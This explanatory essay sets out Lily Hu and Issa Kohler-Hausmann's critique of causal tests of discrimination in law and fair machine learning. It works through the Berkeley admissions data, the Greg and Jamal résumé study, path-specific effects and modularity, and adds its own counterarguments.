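# Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann on the limits of causal methods for fairness

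## What did Kohler-Hausmann object to in causal tests of discrimination?

Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu are scholars at Yale who argue that measuring what race or sex causes is not enough to define or detect discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann teaches law and sociology, and Hu is a philosopher. According to the announcement of her talk *Equality, Identity, and Causality*, Hu earned two Harvard doctorates in 2022, one in philosophy with a dissertation on causation in the social world and one in applied mathematics with a dissertation on algorithmic fairness. Their two joint papers are *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), on software that makes predictions about people, and *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (2024), on studies of how a person's perceived race changes the way others treat them. Much of the argument in these papers starts from a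 long law review article that Kohler-Hausmann had earlier written alone.

The argument matters for algorithms because programmers who want a fair prediction tool must define fairness in terms a computer can handle. For example, a tool might estimate whether a defendant out on bail will be rearrested, using features such as age, occupation, income, prior convictions and possibly race or sex. Some definitions of fairness compare statistics across groups, such as how often the tool wrongly flags Black and white defendants. Under a newer approach, causal fairness, whether a decision is fair depends on which causal effects of race or sex reach it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that researchers have produced many definitions of fairness but hardly asked what a racial or sex group is.

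Kohler-Hausmann's article was drawing attention outside law by 2019, when Phenomenal World's *Original & Forgery*, a digest of recommended reading, recommended it to people following the dispute over COMPAS. COMPAS is a risk score for criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had investigated in 2016. The same item announced a forthcoming post by Hu on these themes.

### Direct and indirect effects at Berkeley

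A causal diagram uses points to represent variables and arrows to represent causal influence, and the arrows never form a loop. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to popularise these diagrams, and one of his standard examples is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. According to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women.

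In the two majors that were easiest to get into, out of six, women were admitted at higher rates than men (82% against 62%, and 68% against 63%). In the other four, the difference was never more than four points and went either way. But about half of the men who applied to the six majors applied to the two easiest, compared with only 7% of the women. University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* recalculates the overall rates with the same weight on each major for both sexes and gets 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of that four-point lead comes from a single major, where 108 women and more than 800 men applied, so it is weak evidence of a general preference for women. The finding that the men's lead disappears is better supported.

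Pearl's diagram of the case has three arrows: from sex to admission, from sex to choice of department, and from choice of department to admission. The direct effect of sex on admission is the effect that bypasses the intermediate variables drawn in the diagram, here the choice of department. The indirect effect is the one that passes through them. A path-specific effect is the part of a causal effect that travels along chosen arrows, which becomes useful once a diagram has more routes than this one. To isolate the direct effect, one imagines sending every applicant to the same department and changing only the sex on the form:

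P(admitted | do(sex = male), do(department = d)) − P(admitted | do(sex = female), do(department = d))

The "do" marks a value that someone sets rather than one an analyst observes. The calculation relies on modularity, the assumption that you can change one causal link in a model without changing the others.

An invented example shows how a gap of Berkeley's size can be wholly indirect. Suppose department A admits 60% of its applicants and department B admits 20%, regardless of sex. Department A receives applications from 60% of the men and 37.5% of the women, and everyone else applies to B.

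- Men: 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.44
- Women: 0.375 × 0.60 + 0.625 × 0.20 = 0.35

The direct effect is zero in both departments, but the totals match Berkeley's. The nine-point gap is the difference in where men and women apply (22.5 points) multiplied by the difference between the departments' admission rates (40 points). With real data, an analyst would also have to account for confounders, factors that distort the measured effect unless they are held equal. The applicants' qualifications are the obvious candidate.

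Pearl treats the direct effect as intentional discrimination, so on his reading the invented university does not discriminate. Whether that settles the matter depends partly on what sex is. If sex is a bodily trait, then it influences a later choice of department. Someone who thinks of sex as a social status will say that expectations about which subjects suit men and which suit women are part of that status, and will wonder what a causal arrow from sex to department choice could mean. Social constructivism about race is the parallel view that social practices, meanings and inequalities, rather than biology, make racial categories. Constructivists still think race is real. They hold that slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation turned certain physical features into markers of rank, and that the ranking has real effects.

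### The résumé experiment

Berkeley's records leave doubt because the applicants may have differed in ways that nobody wrote down. To remove that doubt, researchers run experiments called audit studies, which present decision-makers with matched candidates who differ in a sign of race or sex, such as a name. In one of the best known, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers.

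They searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for names far more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not hear them as Black names, even though the birth records showed that they were. They answered most job advertisements with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose which one of each pair would carry a Black-sounding name.

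Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a ratio of 1.5. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Stronger résumés raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, a rise too small to distinguish from chance.

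Since the names were assigned at random, Bertrand and Mullainathan wrote that any differences were "caused solely by the race manipulation". They were more careful in a footnote, where they wrote that the effects, strictly speaking, concern how racial a name sounds. They also used data on mothers' education to check whether employers might be reading social class into the names, and found little sign of it.

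### Race as a treatment

Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) opens with a lawsuit, *United States v. Johnson* (2015), in which the Justice Department accused the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, of targeting Latino drivers. One of its experts posted two observers in parked cars to count traffic violations and note which drivers looked Hispanic. The judge threw this evidence out as subjective, while implying that observers could easily pick out Black drivers. A second expert analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms, but the judge objected that the forms did not show whether Latino and other drivers had behaved alike once stopped. The government lost. Kohler-Hausmann thinks such disputes are really about what race is and what people may fairly do in response to it, even though they look like disputes over method.

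Her target is what she calls the counterfactual causal model of discrimination. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) puts the usual test as whether a person's treatment would have been worse had their race, and only their race, been different. Statisticians write the effect of a treatment on one person as

effect = Y(treated) − Y(untreated)

where Y is the outcome. Nobody ever observes both terms for the same person, so researchers assign the treatment at random, or compare people who match on everything else that matters.

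Many statisticians in this tradition deny that race can be a treatment. Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation", and no experimenter can change a driver's race at a traffic stop. Timing is also a problem, because a person's schooling, income and way of speaking all develop after birth, under the influence of race. An analyst who holds them equal therefore removes part of the effect being measured. Kohler-Hausmann illustrates this by saying that there is no white Eddie Murphy, alike in everything else, to compare with the real one.

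In 2011, James Greiner and Rubin proposed a way around both difficulties. They defined the treatment as the decision-maker's perception of a person's race, which occurs when an employer or a police officer takes that person to be Black or white. Researchers can vary this perception. Schooling and income come before it, so researchers can hold them equal without contradiction. The approach also fits a common view of liability, under which an employer is responsible for the hiring decision but not for the schools the applicants attended.

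Eddie Murphy had already staged the experiment in a 1984 sketch for the television show *Saturday Night Live*. Made up as a white man, he gets a free newspaper and then a $50,000 bank loan without showing identification.

Kohler-Hausmann grants that perceived race removes the practical obstacle to manipulation, but she thinks the deeper problem is conceptual. For race to be a treatment, it must be separable from everything else about the candidate, which has to stay the same. She argues that this separation would work only if race were nothing more than its signs, such as skin colour, a name or an accent. Freckles can be separated in this way, because an employer could dislike them without having any further thoughts about the people who have them. Race is different on the constructivist view, because its signs matter only through what they have come to mean, and those meanings affect how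 the employer reads everything else about the candidate.

Kohler-Hausmann explains the difference between sign and category with an imaginary island. Its upper class, the Royals, wear purple capes and carry sticks, and other islanders step off the sidewalk when a Royal approaches. A visiting anthropologist might ask whether they would step aside for the same walker without the cape, all else equal. But all else would not be equal, because the islanders would no longer see the walker as a Royal. Even with a correct answer, the anthropologist could not tell whether they step aside out of deference or from a habit of sharing narrow sidewalks. To tell the difference, she would have to find out what being a Royal involves on the island.

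Kohler-Hausmann argues that discrimination is a thick ethical concept, an idea she borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A thick concept both describes an act and evaluates it, as "cruelty" does, while a thin one such as "wrong" condemns an act without saying what kind of act it was. To call a refusal to hire discriminatory is to say that it was wrong in a particular way, because of how it dealt with a social category. She defines discrimination as an action or practice that acts on or reproduces some aspect of the category in a morally objectionable way.

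Kohler-Hausmann holds that the link between the act and the category is a constitutive relation, one that makes a thing the kind of thing it is rather than causing it. When a spoon breaks a wine glass, the blow is the cause, and the glass's fragility consists in its molecular structure. She argues that "because of race" works like "because it was fragile".

A theory of discrimination therefore needs an account of the social meanings and practices that make up the category, in order to explain what separates race from freckles. It also needs a moral theory of what is fair in a particular setting, such as hiring or policing, given what the category is. Without that moral theory, there is no ground for condemning a difference in treatment.

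### What an audit study can show

Kohler-Hausmann calls audit studies important and valuable, and says they certainly can produce evidence of discrimination. But she objects to the claim that they measure the effect of race alone on otherwise identical candidates.

Kohler-Hausmann asks the reader to try designing such an experiment. The researcher wants a Black and a white applicant with equal schooling and gives each a high school diploma. But American cities have long had separate and unequal schools, and an employer who knows this may value the two diplomas differently. The researcher could put the Black applicant in a well-known, mostly white school, but that may make the employer suspicious for other reasons. An integrated school is another option, but some cities have hardly any. Each fix requires knowing how race works and judging which differences an employer may fairly consider.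 If the researcher kept making these fixes, they would eventually remove every consequence of race except its physical sign, and the experiment would measure a dislike of that sign. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that such a dislike, cut off from history, would justify civil rights laws and agencies to enforce them. Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding that the same résumé improvements helped much less under a Black name is consistent with her view but does not prove it.

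Defenders of audit studies have a good reply. If employers read the same diploma differently under the name Lakisha, that reading is one of the ways the name lost the applicant a callback, and the experiment's result includes its effect. Because names are assigned at random, the name is the only systematic difference between the résumés, and nobody has to believe that race is a bodily trait. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger defends causal tests on related grounds in a 2021 preprint, *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*. He points out that many experiments manipulate a signal through which race influences an outcome, rather than race itself. He accepts that what counts as a signal for race is partly a sociological and normative question, but holds that investigators can take this into account and still use counterfactual tests. He called this complication "an additional issue"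 in the preprint and "significant philosophical complications" in the published version, *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*.

Kohler-Hausmann's article contains an answer, though it was published earlier. She prefers to speak of signalled race and does not dispute that changing the signal can change the outcome, but she denies that this identifies discrimination. If a man and a woman apply for jobs with identical résumés and in identical skirts, and employers turn the man away more often, then a change of sex would have changed the result. But whether the employers discriminated depends on what one thinks workplaces may fairly expect of men's and women's dress. She makes a similar point about the lawsuit over admissions at Harvard, where the plaintiffs' expert calculated that a certain Asian American applicant with a 25% chance of admission would have had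 more than a 36% chance as a white applicant and more than a 95% chance as an African American one. People can accept such figures for the sake of argument and still disagree about whether Harvard wronged anyone. In her view, the résumé study is persuasive because nearly everyone already believes that employers should treat Emily and Lakisha alike when their credentials match.

That objection works against anyone who thinks the number settles the moral question. It is weaker against Weinberger, who concedes the need for a normative premise and maintains only that the counterfactual helps establish discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann's own definition seems to need the counterfactual too. To conclude that a particular employer acted on what Blackness means in America, and was not just short of interview slots, one would want to know how the employer treated similar résumés under other names.

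### Police departments and courts

Her case is stronger where no clean experiment is possible. The stops at issue in *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013) resulted from patrol plans, performance targets and pressure from commanders as well as officers' choices on the street. The New York Police Department had some 36,000 officers, so it is hard to say whose perception of race would be the treatment. A commander who sends more patrols to a neighbourhood already knows who lives there, so there is no point before that knowledge at which to start the comparison.

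Courts that still require defendants to point to a comparable white person who was treated better can set a standard that hardly any defendant will meet. In a 2015 New York case over staged robberies, for which Kohler-Hausmann wrote an expert report, none of the 95 defendants in eighteen prosecutions was white. The judge refused to order the government to hand over its records, partly because the defence could not identify a comparable white person whom agents had heard about and left alone. Where segregation has put Black and white residents in very different circumstances, there may be no such person to find, so deeper inequality makes discrimination harder to prove.

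American law separates disparate treatment, treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected status, from disparate impact, which arises when a rule that looks neutral falls harder on one group. Lawyers often explain the difference by saying that race causes disparate treatment, while something merely correlated with race causes disparate impact. Kohler-Hausmann thinks a constructivist cannot draw the line this way, because some of the supposedly neutral factors are part of what the category is. Her example is a state preschool programme open only to children who have never worn pink. The rule does not mention sex, but only someone who took gender to be purely biological would call it neutral. She says the law could still draw the line in other ways, provided that judges defend them on moral grounds, but she does not supply those grounds. The article leaves both the account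 of race and the theory of fairness as what she calls black boxes, and a judge who was persuaded by it would still have no rule for deciding *Johnson*.

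## How do Lily Hu's own writings extend that objection?

Hu published a two-part post in Phenomenal World in October 2019. The first part, *Disparate Causes, pt. I*, begins by explaining why researchers on algorithmic fairness turned to causal methods. Their earlier work had followed disparate impact law. A company sued over a hiring test with unequal results across groups may answer that the test serves a legitimate business purpose, and the person suing then has to find another test that serves the purpose with less disparity. Computer scientists translated this into statistical comparisons between groups, but such comparisons do not show why the groups differ. A lender that refuses loans by zip code can shut out Black applicants without asking about race, while another lender's disparity may have an innocent explanation. Causal methods seemed able to distinguish these cases.

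Hu takes from Kohler-Hausmann the claim that a constructivist cannot treat race as a single point in a diagram, separate from schooling or income. She adds an argument about what discrimination would amount to if race really were a surface trait. The résumé experiment disturbs people because a name has no bearing on how well someone would do the job. Hu argues that if the names were only names, an employer who preferred Greg would only be irrational.

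She tests this idea by imagining a study, which nobody seems to have run, with fictitious applicants named Katie and Claire. Employers might well favour one of them. If discrimination were only irrational decision-making, that result should interest researchers more than the Greg and Jamal result, because it would be much stranger. Researchers choose Greg and Jamal because those names evoke what it has meant to be white or Black in the United States.

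Kohler-Hausmann had already used her example of freckles to distinguish discrimination from irrationality. Hu supports the same point by looking at which experiments people think are worth running.

A defender of the causal test can reply that legislators decide, for historical reasons, which categories to protect, and that the test only establishes whether one of those categories made a difference. On this view, a preference for Katies is odd but lawful. Hu's example does not refute this position, but anyone who holds it concedes, as Weinberger does, that a causal effect is not enough.

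### Which white Greg?

Hu ends part I by asking whether any experiment could fit the constructivist view, and says that Kohler-Hausmann proposes one. Hu quotes a sentence about the "ideal experiment to detect discrimination", in which the researcher cancels out the average differences that racial institutions have produced. In the original, Kohler-Hausmann is working out what the counterfactual causal model would demand if followed to the end, not proposing an experiment. On the next page she rejects the ideal as merely a test of distaste for physical signs. The misreading does little damage to Hu's own argument, since she goes on to criticise the methods she presents as a response to the supposed proposal.

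Those methods judge a decision by path-specific effects. Hu explains in *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) that the programmer draws a causal diagram, marks each path from race to the decision as fair or unfair, and corrects the variables on the unfair paths. She imagines Jamal, a Black high school junior whose grade average depends partly on what he knows and partly on his race, because his school is hostile to Black students. The programmer would remove the influence that race has on the callback through his grades, but keep the influence that his knowledge has through them. Hu considers this a significant advance on the direct effect, because it accounts for how race affected Jamal's life before the employer saw his application.

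To make the correction, the programmer needs to know what average Jamal would have had as a white student. Jamal has a 3.7 average at Pomona High School, which Hu describes as predominantly Black, and she offers three candidates for his white counterpart, Greg. If the employer called back only applicants with an average of at least 3.85, a rule invented here for illustration, Jamal would not get a call.

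| Greg's school | Adjustment | Greg's average | Does Greg get a call? | Verdict on the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomona | None | 3.7 | No | No discrimination |
| Pomona | Black-white gap at Pomona | 3.9 | Yes | Discrimination |
| Diamond Ranch, described as predominantly white | Nationwide Black-white gap | 3.82 | No | No discrimination |

The employer applies the same rule to everyone and counts as discriminating only if the adjustment is at least 0.15. With a cutoff of 3.8, the Greg at Diamond Ranch would get a call too. Hu mentions other options, such as a statewide gap or a gap among juniors only. She says each has as much basis in fact as the others, and she doubts that anyone reasons about racial equality by choosing between them.

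The choice is narrower than she suggests. One of the adjusted Gregs stays at Pomona and the other attends Diamond Ranch, so the programmer must first decide whether the influence of race on which school a student attends is unfair. After that, much of the work is ordinary estimation. If good local data exist, a nationwide gap is a poor guide to what one school did to its students, and any raw gap may mix the effect of race with confounders. But the programmer cannot settle from any data whether Jamal's employer should make allowance for the school he attended, or tell from an average gap how much hostility Jamal himself met.

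*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) tries to turn Kohler-Hausmann's criticism into a working test. It sums up her view as "fairness given the difference", a phrase she used on a conference panel in 2021. The test compares how a system treats people who resemble the complainant with how it treats people who resemble the complainant's counterpart, a version of the complainant with race and everything downstream of it changed. It changes more than race alone because it treats race as a social construct. This answers the complaint that causal tests leave everything but race unchanged. But whoever runs the test must still supply the causal diagram, and therefore choose which Greg to use as the comparison.

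In *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, a 2023 post on a statistics blog, Jessica presents Hu's example as typical of what happens when people bring causal methods into machine learning. The methods are elegant, but experts still have to agree on which paths are fair and which population to use for the estimates. One commenter objected that Pearl is asking about the employer's intent, while Hu is asking about disparity.

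Another commenter replied with the example of an employer who bans afros and other high-volume hairstyles for everyone. A white employee with an afro would get the same reprimand, so race has no direct effect once hair is held equal, but the rule burdens Black employees more. If the employer has no racial motive, the distinction between intent and disparity still holds here, and a lawyer would call the case disparate impact. The same commenter also raised the harder question of whether changing an employee's race in the thought experiment should change their hair as well.

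### Is the method circular?

Hu also criticizes path-specific methods more broadly. If their results match people's views about what a fair procedure would produce, the labels "fair" and "unfair" will seem correct, but only in what she calls a tautological way. If the results don't match, people will change the labels. She therefore wonders what the causal reasoning adds.

Hu is right that the labels come from outside the method, but the method can still provide information that the labels don't contain. At Berkeley, someone could label choice of department as fair and still not know whether women fared worse within departments. In Jamal's case, whether a hostile school lowers grades by 0.2 points or by 0.02 is a causal question, and under the invented cutoff the answer determines whether his counterpart gets a call. Someone who thought the employer had done nothing wrong might change their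 mind on learning that the figure was 0.2. The method is circular only if people always revise the labels and never their view of the outcome. In practice, people do both when they reason about morality, and Hu's complaint would apply equally to any moral principle that they test against cases.

Hu would rather start from outcomes, such as the single-digit number of Black students admitted to Stuyvesant High School, an elite public school in New York City. She thinks people can judge this outcome by asking what such schools are for and how much racial balance they should have, without tracing any causal path. Similarly, she thinks the health that Black people would have had in some counterfactual scenario is irrelevant to whether the health gap between Black and white Americans is unjust, "let alone what can be done to remedy it."

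That last remark goes too far. People can condemn the gap without knowing its causes, but they cannot do much to close it without knowing whether it comes from polluted air, poor hospitals or something else. The remark is easier to defend if Hu means only the question of how healthy Black people would be if they were white. She grants that causal thinking can inform moral judgment and that drawing diagrams might improve public debate.

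### The shrinking direct effect

A year later, in *Direct Effects* (2020), Hu returned to the simpler test, which equates discrimination with the direct effect of race. She starts with a 2018 National Academy of Sciences report on policing, which noted that there were many racial disparities but often little data on whether race influences policing "in a causal sense". An officer who stops a Black pedestrian but not a white one may be reacting to nervous behaviour, a dark alley or a suspect's description. Researchers therefore try to remove the influence of such factors and treat any remaining effect of race as discrimination. Hu argues that the size of that effect depends on how much detail the researcher puts into the causal diagram.

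Suppose that race lowers Black workers' wages by $10,000 a year, and that $6,000 of this comes from a segregated labour market steering them into worse-paid positions. (The figures are invented and assume that the effects add up.) One economist draws a single arrow from race to wages, while another adds a point for labour market position between the two.

- Without labour market position in the diagram: direct effect $10,000
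- With labour market position in the diagram: indirect effect $6,000, direct effect $4,000

Both economists believe that segregation accounts for $6,000, but the one with the simpler diagram treats it as background, just as people say that a match caused a fire without mentioning the oxygen. If discrimination is the direct effect, that economist has found $10,000 of it and the other has found $4,000. A third economist who added a point for neighbourhood that accounted for another $3,000 would find only $1,000.

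Hu acknowledges that statisticians know adding variables can shrink an estimate. The total effect is $10,000 in every version. She objects to calling the remainder discrimination. People who call it that often assume it reflects racial animus, a dislike of Black people, but Hu replies that no experiment can isolate animus. Taken literally, the résumé study would show a dislike of people named Jamal, and readers infer a dislike of Black people because of what they already know about race. Bertrand and Mullainathan used a range of names, so a reaction peculiar to one name cannot explain their result. But animus is still an inference, because an employer who expected less of the schools that Black applicants had attended might reject Jamal without disliking anyone.

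If animus does not define the direct effect, the direct effect is whatever remains after analysts remove everything else, and they need a rule for what to remove. One option is to ignore whatever happened before the application reached the employer, as Greiner and Rubin's approach does. This would give a fairly stable answer, but it depends on a moral view about responsibility, and Hu objects that researchers present such views as technical decisions.

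Hu finds a moral view in the résumé study too. The researchers gave Greg and Jamal the same qualifications but did not specify that both liked green or kept guinea pigs, because such a difference would not excuse an employer for treating them differently. Hu accepts that the study is evidence of discrimination, but denies that discrimination consists in the gap in callbacks. She regards the absence of a gap as a low bar for fairness.

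### Statistics in court

In discrimination suits, Hu writes, the opposing experts often argue about whether

P(outcome | X, race = Black) = P(outcome | X, race = white)

where X stands for everything relevant. They mostly agree on how to calculate the two sides, and disagree about what belongs in X. An example in Hu's *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference* concerns sentencing. One expert wants to compare only defendants with the same history of parole violations. Another objects that race influences parole violations, so holding them equal distorts the effect of race.

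The same essay discusses a dispute among social scientists over police records, which cover only the people officers stopped. To illustrate the problem with an invented example, suppose officers stop 100 white people, all for serious reasons, and use force on 20. They stop 100 Black people for equally serious reasons and use force on 24, and stop another 100 Black people for jaywalking and use force on 8. The records then show force in 20% of stops of white people and 16% of stops of Black people. Officers appear gentler with Black people, although they use force on them more often in serious stops and stop no white people for jaywalking.

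Some of the researchers argued that biased stops make the usual estimates wrong. Others answered that different biases might cancel out. Choosing between these positions depends on assumptions about how policing works, so Hu concludes that a disagreement about method is often a disagreement about race. But she does not want critics of the police to give up on statistics. She calls empirical analyses "potential allies" of progressive lawyers, though not automatic ones.

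### From diagrams to causation itself

Hu's later academic papers put the problem in more philosophical terms. In *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* (2023, in print 2024), she asks when a decision based on a factor correlated with race is a decision based on race. She accuses causal approaches of "metaphysical timidity" and argues that a constructivist theory of race gives a principled answer to this question. She had presented the paper's argument in a 2022 talk.

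*Direct Effects* suggests what such an answer might be. Hu points out that an analyst who draws police surveillance of public housing as a separate point in a diagram has assumed that the decision to watch public housing is not a decision about race. A constructivist can reject that assumption, but then has to say which other differences between racial groups are part of race. Income, health and schooling also differ by race in the United States. If all of them are part of what race is, every bank that checks an applicant's income bases its decision on race.

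In *Sex Discrimination, Normativity, and Begging the Causal Question* (2025), Hu addresses philosophers who define discrimination causally, so that an employer discriminates by sex if sex causes the bad outcome in the right way. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, she argues that attempts to settle the causal question end up begging it. Kohler-Hausmann's example of the man in a skirt shows how this can happen. If the right comparison is a woman in a skirt, he lost the job because of his sex. If it is a woman who also broke the dress code for her sex, he may have lost it for breaking a dress code. The choice depends on whether separate dress codes are fair, which is much of what people wanted the causal test to settle.

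In the essays, moral judgments guide the choice of diagram and determine which effects count as unfair. In *Normative Facts and Causal Structure*, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming, Hu makes the stronger claim that where race and sex are concerned, what causes what depends on moral and political facts. Her argument centres on a puzzle about how audit studies investigate the causal significance of race and sex.

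This is hard to reconcile with the wage example, in which the economists agreed about the causal facts and differed only over what to draw. A critic could also accept the essays' argument and still reject this one. Moral views may determine which comparison is worth making, but once researchers have chosen the names and sent out the résumés, the callback rates do not depend on what is fair.

*Making models up* (2025), Hu's paper on causation in general, addresses the fact that nearly all model-based theories of causation give different verdicts on the same case when the model changes. If this happens with causes of every kind, the two wage diagrams in *Direct Effects* may reveal a weakness of causal models in general rather than anything special about race. Hu could answer that the choice of model matters more when it determines whether someone has suffered discrimination. Another forthcoming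 paper, *Race, Reasons, and Acting on the Basis of Race (As a Reason)*, examines what people are considering when they consider race, and what it is to act on that consideration.

Hu ended *Direct Effects* with doubts about modularity. She asked why we should expect race to influence police killings as it does now if Black and white Americans had the same incomes, and why we should care about estimates that assume it would. Her recent talks are more hopeful. In *How Race Makes a Difference* (2025) and *Racial difference and difference-making* (2026), she describes a conflict between two widely held ideas. One is that a cause makes a difference when conditions are otherwise equal. The other is that social inequalities define racial groups. If the second idea is right, making two people otherwise equal removes the differences that put them in different groups. She says she wants to resolve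 this conflict "without giving up on the scientific project of causal inquiry about race".

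## Why do Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say sex and race cannot be separated from their effects?

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann go beyond asking which causal diagram to draw. They argue that no diagram can be right if it shows sex as one point and the social patterns that go with being a man or a woman as other points. They mostly discuss sex but mean the argument to cover race too. It runs roughly as follows:

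1. A causal diagram with separate points for sex, choice of department and career goals assumes modularity, so each link must be able to change without the others.
2. Sex discrimination is wrong in a distinctive way. It differs morally from an odd dislike of a bodily trait.
3. It could be wrong in that way only if belonging to a sex consists partly in social practices and meanings, including what men and women tend to study and what careers people expect of them.
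4. So these patterns are part of what sex is, not effects of it.
5. Changing the patterns would therefore change what sex is and how it influences decisions, which violates modularity.
6. So the direct effect of sex in such a diagram cannot show whether a decision is discriminatory. That takes a model of what makes up the category, and a moral theory of how people may act on it.

### Why a direct effect needs modularity

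The paper rewrites Pearl's simple Berkeley diagram as two equations, in which S is sex, D is choice of department and A is admission:

D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

The first equation makes the choice of department depend on sex. The second makes admission depend on both. Putting every applicant in mathematics, as the direct effect requires, means discarding the first equation and writing "D = mathematics" in its place. The direct effect is then

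g(male, mathematics) − g(female, mathematics)

Another version, the natural direct effect, keeps applicants in the departments they chose and changes only the sex on the form. Both versions leave g unchanged. If discarding f also changed g, the analyst would be calculating the difference with a function that no longer applied.

For example, suppose that a mathematics department admits 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women, a direct effect of six percentage points. Suppose also that the admissions committee is less willing to admit women partly because so few apply. If everyone applied to mathematics, so that there were as many women as men, the committee might admit 30% of the men and 29% of the women. The six-point figure would be accurate for today's applicants but would overstate the effect in that world.

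This example alone is not enough to support Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's position. The committee forms its view from the applicants it sees. That is an ordinary causal process, and a modeller could represent it by adding a point to the causal diagram for the share of women among the applicants. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann need the stronger claim that the pattern of applications is part of what sex is, so that no added point could separate sex from its effects.

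### Causes and constituents

They introduce this claim through religion, because most people already accept that being Catholic consists in beliefs, practices and social relations. Someone drawing a causal diagram would have to decide whether attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection cause a person to be Catholic or result from being Catholic. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject both options. A cause exists independently of its effect and comes before it, whereas a constitutive relation holds at a single time. For example, two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom already are a water molecule, so they do not cause one to form later.

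Causal and constitutive relations can both explain why something is so. John is Catholic because his parents raised him in the Church, which is a cause. He is also Catholic because he goes to Mass and accepts Catholic teaching, which is what his being Catholic consists in.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann then imagine an intervention that replaces Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a Jewish temple. Under modularity, this would not change the meaning of "Catholic" or its links to infant baptism and the sacraments. But they say that if every Catholic made the switch, it would be a mistake to keep treating Catholicism as the same thing with the same effects.

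They make the same point about papal infallibility, though they add that it is only an illustration and may not be constitutive. But the Church did not make infallibility a dogma until 1870, and Catholics went to Mass and baptised their children both before and after. This suggests that a category can gain a constituent and keep many of its effects. How badly modularity fails when a constituent changes depends on the case.

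In the Berkeley case, the argument concerns the arrows from sex to choice of department and, in a fuller diagram of Pearl's, to career goals. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann take these arrows to represent the facts that more men than women apply to study mathematics and that people bring up boys to see it as a suitable career. They call mathematics "a male-y thing", a phrase that also covers the habit of associating it with men. A modular diagram implies that sex would mean the same without these facts, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the point of fighting discrimination is to change what sex means.

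They also rename Pearl's "gender" as "sex", because they think only a bodily trait could be as separate as his diagram requires. Pearl's later writing gives them some support. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he says that sex counts as a cause because things such as hormone content and height respond to it.

But the arrow from sex to department can be read more simply, as the effect of being treated as a girl or a boy. Suppose a girl hears at eight that mathematics is for boys, and at twenty-two applies to study history. People treated her as a girl long before she chose a department, and this influenced her choice, so it was a cause even by the paper's own criterion. The overall pattern of men's and women's choices may still be part of what sex means in her society, because that is a claim about a social category, not about one person's life.

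### Attached earlobes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann start from a belief that people worried about biased algorithms already hold, that sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong, and ask what sex would have to be for this to be true. They do not defend social constructivism in full, which they say would take a separate work.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully who had them used to hold her in a headlock. She is failing in her duty to judge applicants on academic grounds, but, as with Kohler-Hausmann's freckles, nobody needs a special law against it. If society steered people with attached earlobes towards the humanities and away from mathematics, such a law would begin to make sense. They conclude that being in the earlobe category would then consist in more than having a certain kind of ear, and that being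 a woman must likewise consist in more than having a certain kind of body.

The second half of the example goes further than the freckles by showing how a trivial trait could become a serious one. It makes a good case that social treatment creates the moral difference, but it does not show that the treatment is part of the category. Hitting someone on the arm is worse if the arm is already broken, but the fracture is not part of what an arm is. Similarly, someone who thinks of sex as bodily can say that rejecting women for their sex is a special wrong because it adds to disadvantages women already face. A causal diagram can include both the trait and the disadvantages.

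Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could answer that an officer who thinks women are unsuited to mathematics is acting on her beliefs about what women are, rather than reacting to their bodies. That describes much sexism fairly, but people can also act on a trait because of its effects. An insurer charges smokers more because of lung disease, yet lung disease is still an effect of smoking.

### A different kind of diagram

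Hu and Kohler-Hausmann still want to use diagrams. They admire Pearl for making researchers state their theories openly, and they propose constitutive diagrams, which would show the practices, beliefs and regularities that make up a category and how these fit together.

A causal analyst asks how many women the mathematics department would admit if the sex on each application were random. Someone using a constitutive diagram would instead ask how the meaning of being a woman would change if, say, women applied to mathematics as often as men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that the causal question helps, because they do not see what women's treatment in an altered world could reveal about discrimination in ours. Their objection is reasonable for a world in which equal numbers of men and women apply to mathematics, but it is weaker for random sex labels, because someone could put those on this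 year's forms without altering society.

The proposal is only a sketch. The paper does not draw a constitutive diagram of sex or give any rules for reasoning with one.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also give no test for deciding which features are constitutive, which is a more serious gap. Hu's public housing example leaves the same gap for race. A police force with a minimum height would be acting on sex if being shorter on average is part of what it is to be a woman, and otherwise on something correlated with sex. Without a test, the rule's critics and defenders can each draw the diagram that suits them.

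### Does changing one applicant change what sex means?

Before the 2020 paper appeared, Pearl had answered a related objection from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist James Heckman, who questioned whether the parts of a causal system can always change separately. Cartwright's example was a carburettor, in which the equations for the flow of gas all depend on one another. Pearl replied that we can reason about an intervention even if nobody can carry it out.

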